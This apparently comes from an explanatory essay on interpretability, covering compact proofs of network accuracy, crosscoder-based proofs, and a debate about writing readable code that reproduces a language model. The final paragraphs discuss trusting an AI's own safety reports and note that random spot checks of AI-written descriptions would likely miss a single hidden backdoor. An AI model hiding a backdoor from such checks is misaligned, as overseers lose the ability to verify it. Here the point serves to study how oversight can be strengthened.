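The network is equally accurate in every row, but the accuracy that each proof can guarantee falls, because a proof must assume the worst case for anything it leaves unexplained. The crudest proof even combines worst cases for two parts of the network that could not occur together on the same input. Among proofs of similar length, the guaranteed accuracy was higher for networks that followed the simple attention pattern more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it tests an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

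Gross and colleagues also estimated how many numbers must still be measured to complete each proof. The 70.2% proof needs about 8,000. The network has only 8,320 parameters, so their understanding made the reasoning millions of times shorter but barely shortened the description of the network.

### Why noise makes proofs long

Small errors that no one can explain are the main obstacle to short proofs. Suppose 100 parts of a network each move a score up or down by 0.01 in ways that nobody understands. If the directions are unrelated, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.1. A proof can't assume that they cancel, so it has to allow for a total of 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the errors won't change the network's answer in practice, but the proof can't rule that out.

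When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately, the combined worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation for why such errors don't build up. One alternative may be to estimate what typically happens instead of requiring strict proof.

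A follow-up, *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), tried to remove the need to write each proof by hand. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, except that one set of features reconstructs the activations of many layers at once. In principle, anyone who has a crosscoder for a model can turn it into a proof automatically. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the proof gave a guarantee for single feedforward layers but not for the whole model.

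Much of the error comes from features that act on the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the features' combined influence on a neuron, so treating each feature separately left out much of that influence. Changing the training raised the strongest feature's share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction accuracy, but the method is still not yet practical for large models.

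### A sketch of code that can talk

Bushnaq's wish for Python code that can talk started an online dispute about how much detail an explanation needs. He compared himself to a seventeenth-century scholar looking at a Toyota Corolla, who needs the idea of a combustion engine before a blueprint of every plate and cable would be useful. Bushnaq thinks it is too early to worry about the trade-off between an explanation's length and its accuracy, since he has no idea how any program could do what GPT-4 does.

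Some people shared the goal but doubted that the principles can be understood separately from the details. They thought that to explain how GPT-4 talks, researchers might need to be able to explain any part of it accurately. Others doubted that the short sketch exists. One commenter guessed that something close to it exists but would be disappointing and mostly unilluminating, and that any illuminating version would be tremendously complex.

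Another participant expected to find a vast number of heuristics, with a few exact algorithms for simple tasks such as modular addition. Several people suggested trying a very small model first. One candidate has a single layer and 21 million parameters, and it writes grammatical stories that make little sense. In one, a boy starts to eat an onion and a few sentences later wonders what a pepper is thinking. One participant estimated that decompiling a model of roughly this kind would produce tens to hundreds of megabytes of tangled code. The network itself is only 42 megabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the readable version might not be smaller.

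A researcher who had worked on the compact proofs objected that Bushnaq was using the wrong length. In this researcher's view, the goal is to shorten the record of running the network on all its training data. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, that record contains roughly 2 × 10²³ calculations.

Someone else asked how much loss in performance Bushnaq would accept, over how wide a range of GPT-4's abilities, and in how many lines of code. These are ε, D and s from the replacement test, and the participants would set them very differently:

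| View | What would count as success |
|---|---|
| Bushnaq's | A program that a person writes without training a network, and that talks reasonably well |
| Principles are enough | A handmade machine that talks in a toy language |
| A pile of heuristics | Long code that predicts text nearly as well as a small model, with a representative sample that people understand |
| Complex but illuminating | A very long description that makes sense to anyone who masters all of it |
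| Compact proofs | A proof that the model predicts well, much shorter than running it |

Bushnaq's program could show how a machine can talk and still fail the replacement test for GPT-4, since it would not have to contain the same knowledge or work in the same way. The long code could pass the test for one small network, but its readers might still be unable to write another. In the debate with Segerie, Bushnaq proposed a stricter aim, a description simpler than the network but equivalent to it, which would both pass the test and show readers how to write such a network.

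### Who has to read it?

Lillicrap and Kording suggest that superhuman machines might understand networks that people never will. Sarkar expects explanations to fall behind as models grow. Studies have repeatedly found that too much information overwhelms people, so a useful explanation can't exceed a certain length. If that length stays fixed, an explanation of a larger model must leave out more. Pictures can sometimes convey more than text for the same effort, but they don't remove the limit.

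A group of people can understand more than one reader can. Few, if any, of the programmers who maintain the Linux kernel know all of it, but they can maintain it because they can understand many of its parts separately. Bushnaq hopes that networks are similar. A laptop may be running a few programs that seldom interact, but someone who saw only a record of its transistors would think that everything affected everything else. If a surrogate also consisted of parts that seldom interact, a thousand engineers could divide the work of checking it, and it would be reasonable to set s for the whole group.

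If the parts do interact, the engineers would need to check each part and also explain how the errors combine. A surrogate with 10,000 parts has about 50 million pairs, and the compact proofs show that errors too small to matter in any one part can still ruin a guarantee about the whole.

An AI system could read code of any length, but its report that the code is safe would be the output of another network, which people would then have to trust. A formal proof avoids this problem because a simple program can check each step, no matter who or what found the proof. With such a proof, people would know how well the network performs, though they might not know why.

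People could also have an AI system describe every part of a surrogate, then check a random sample of the descriptions by using them to predict what the parts do. If there are a million parts and 1% of the descriptions are wrong, a sample of 300 would include at least one wrong description about 95% of the time. If only one description is wrong, the same sample would miss it 99.97% of the time, so this check is of little use against a single hidden backdoor.
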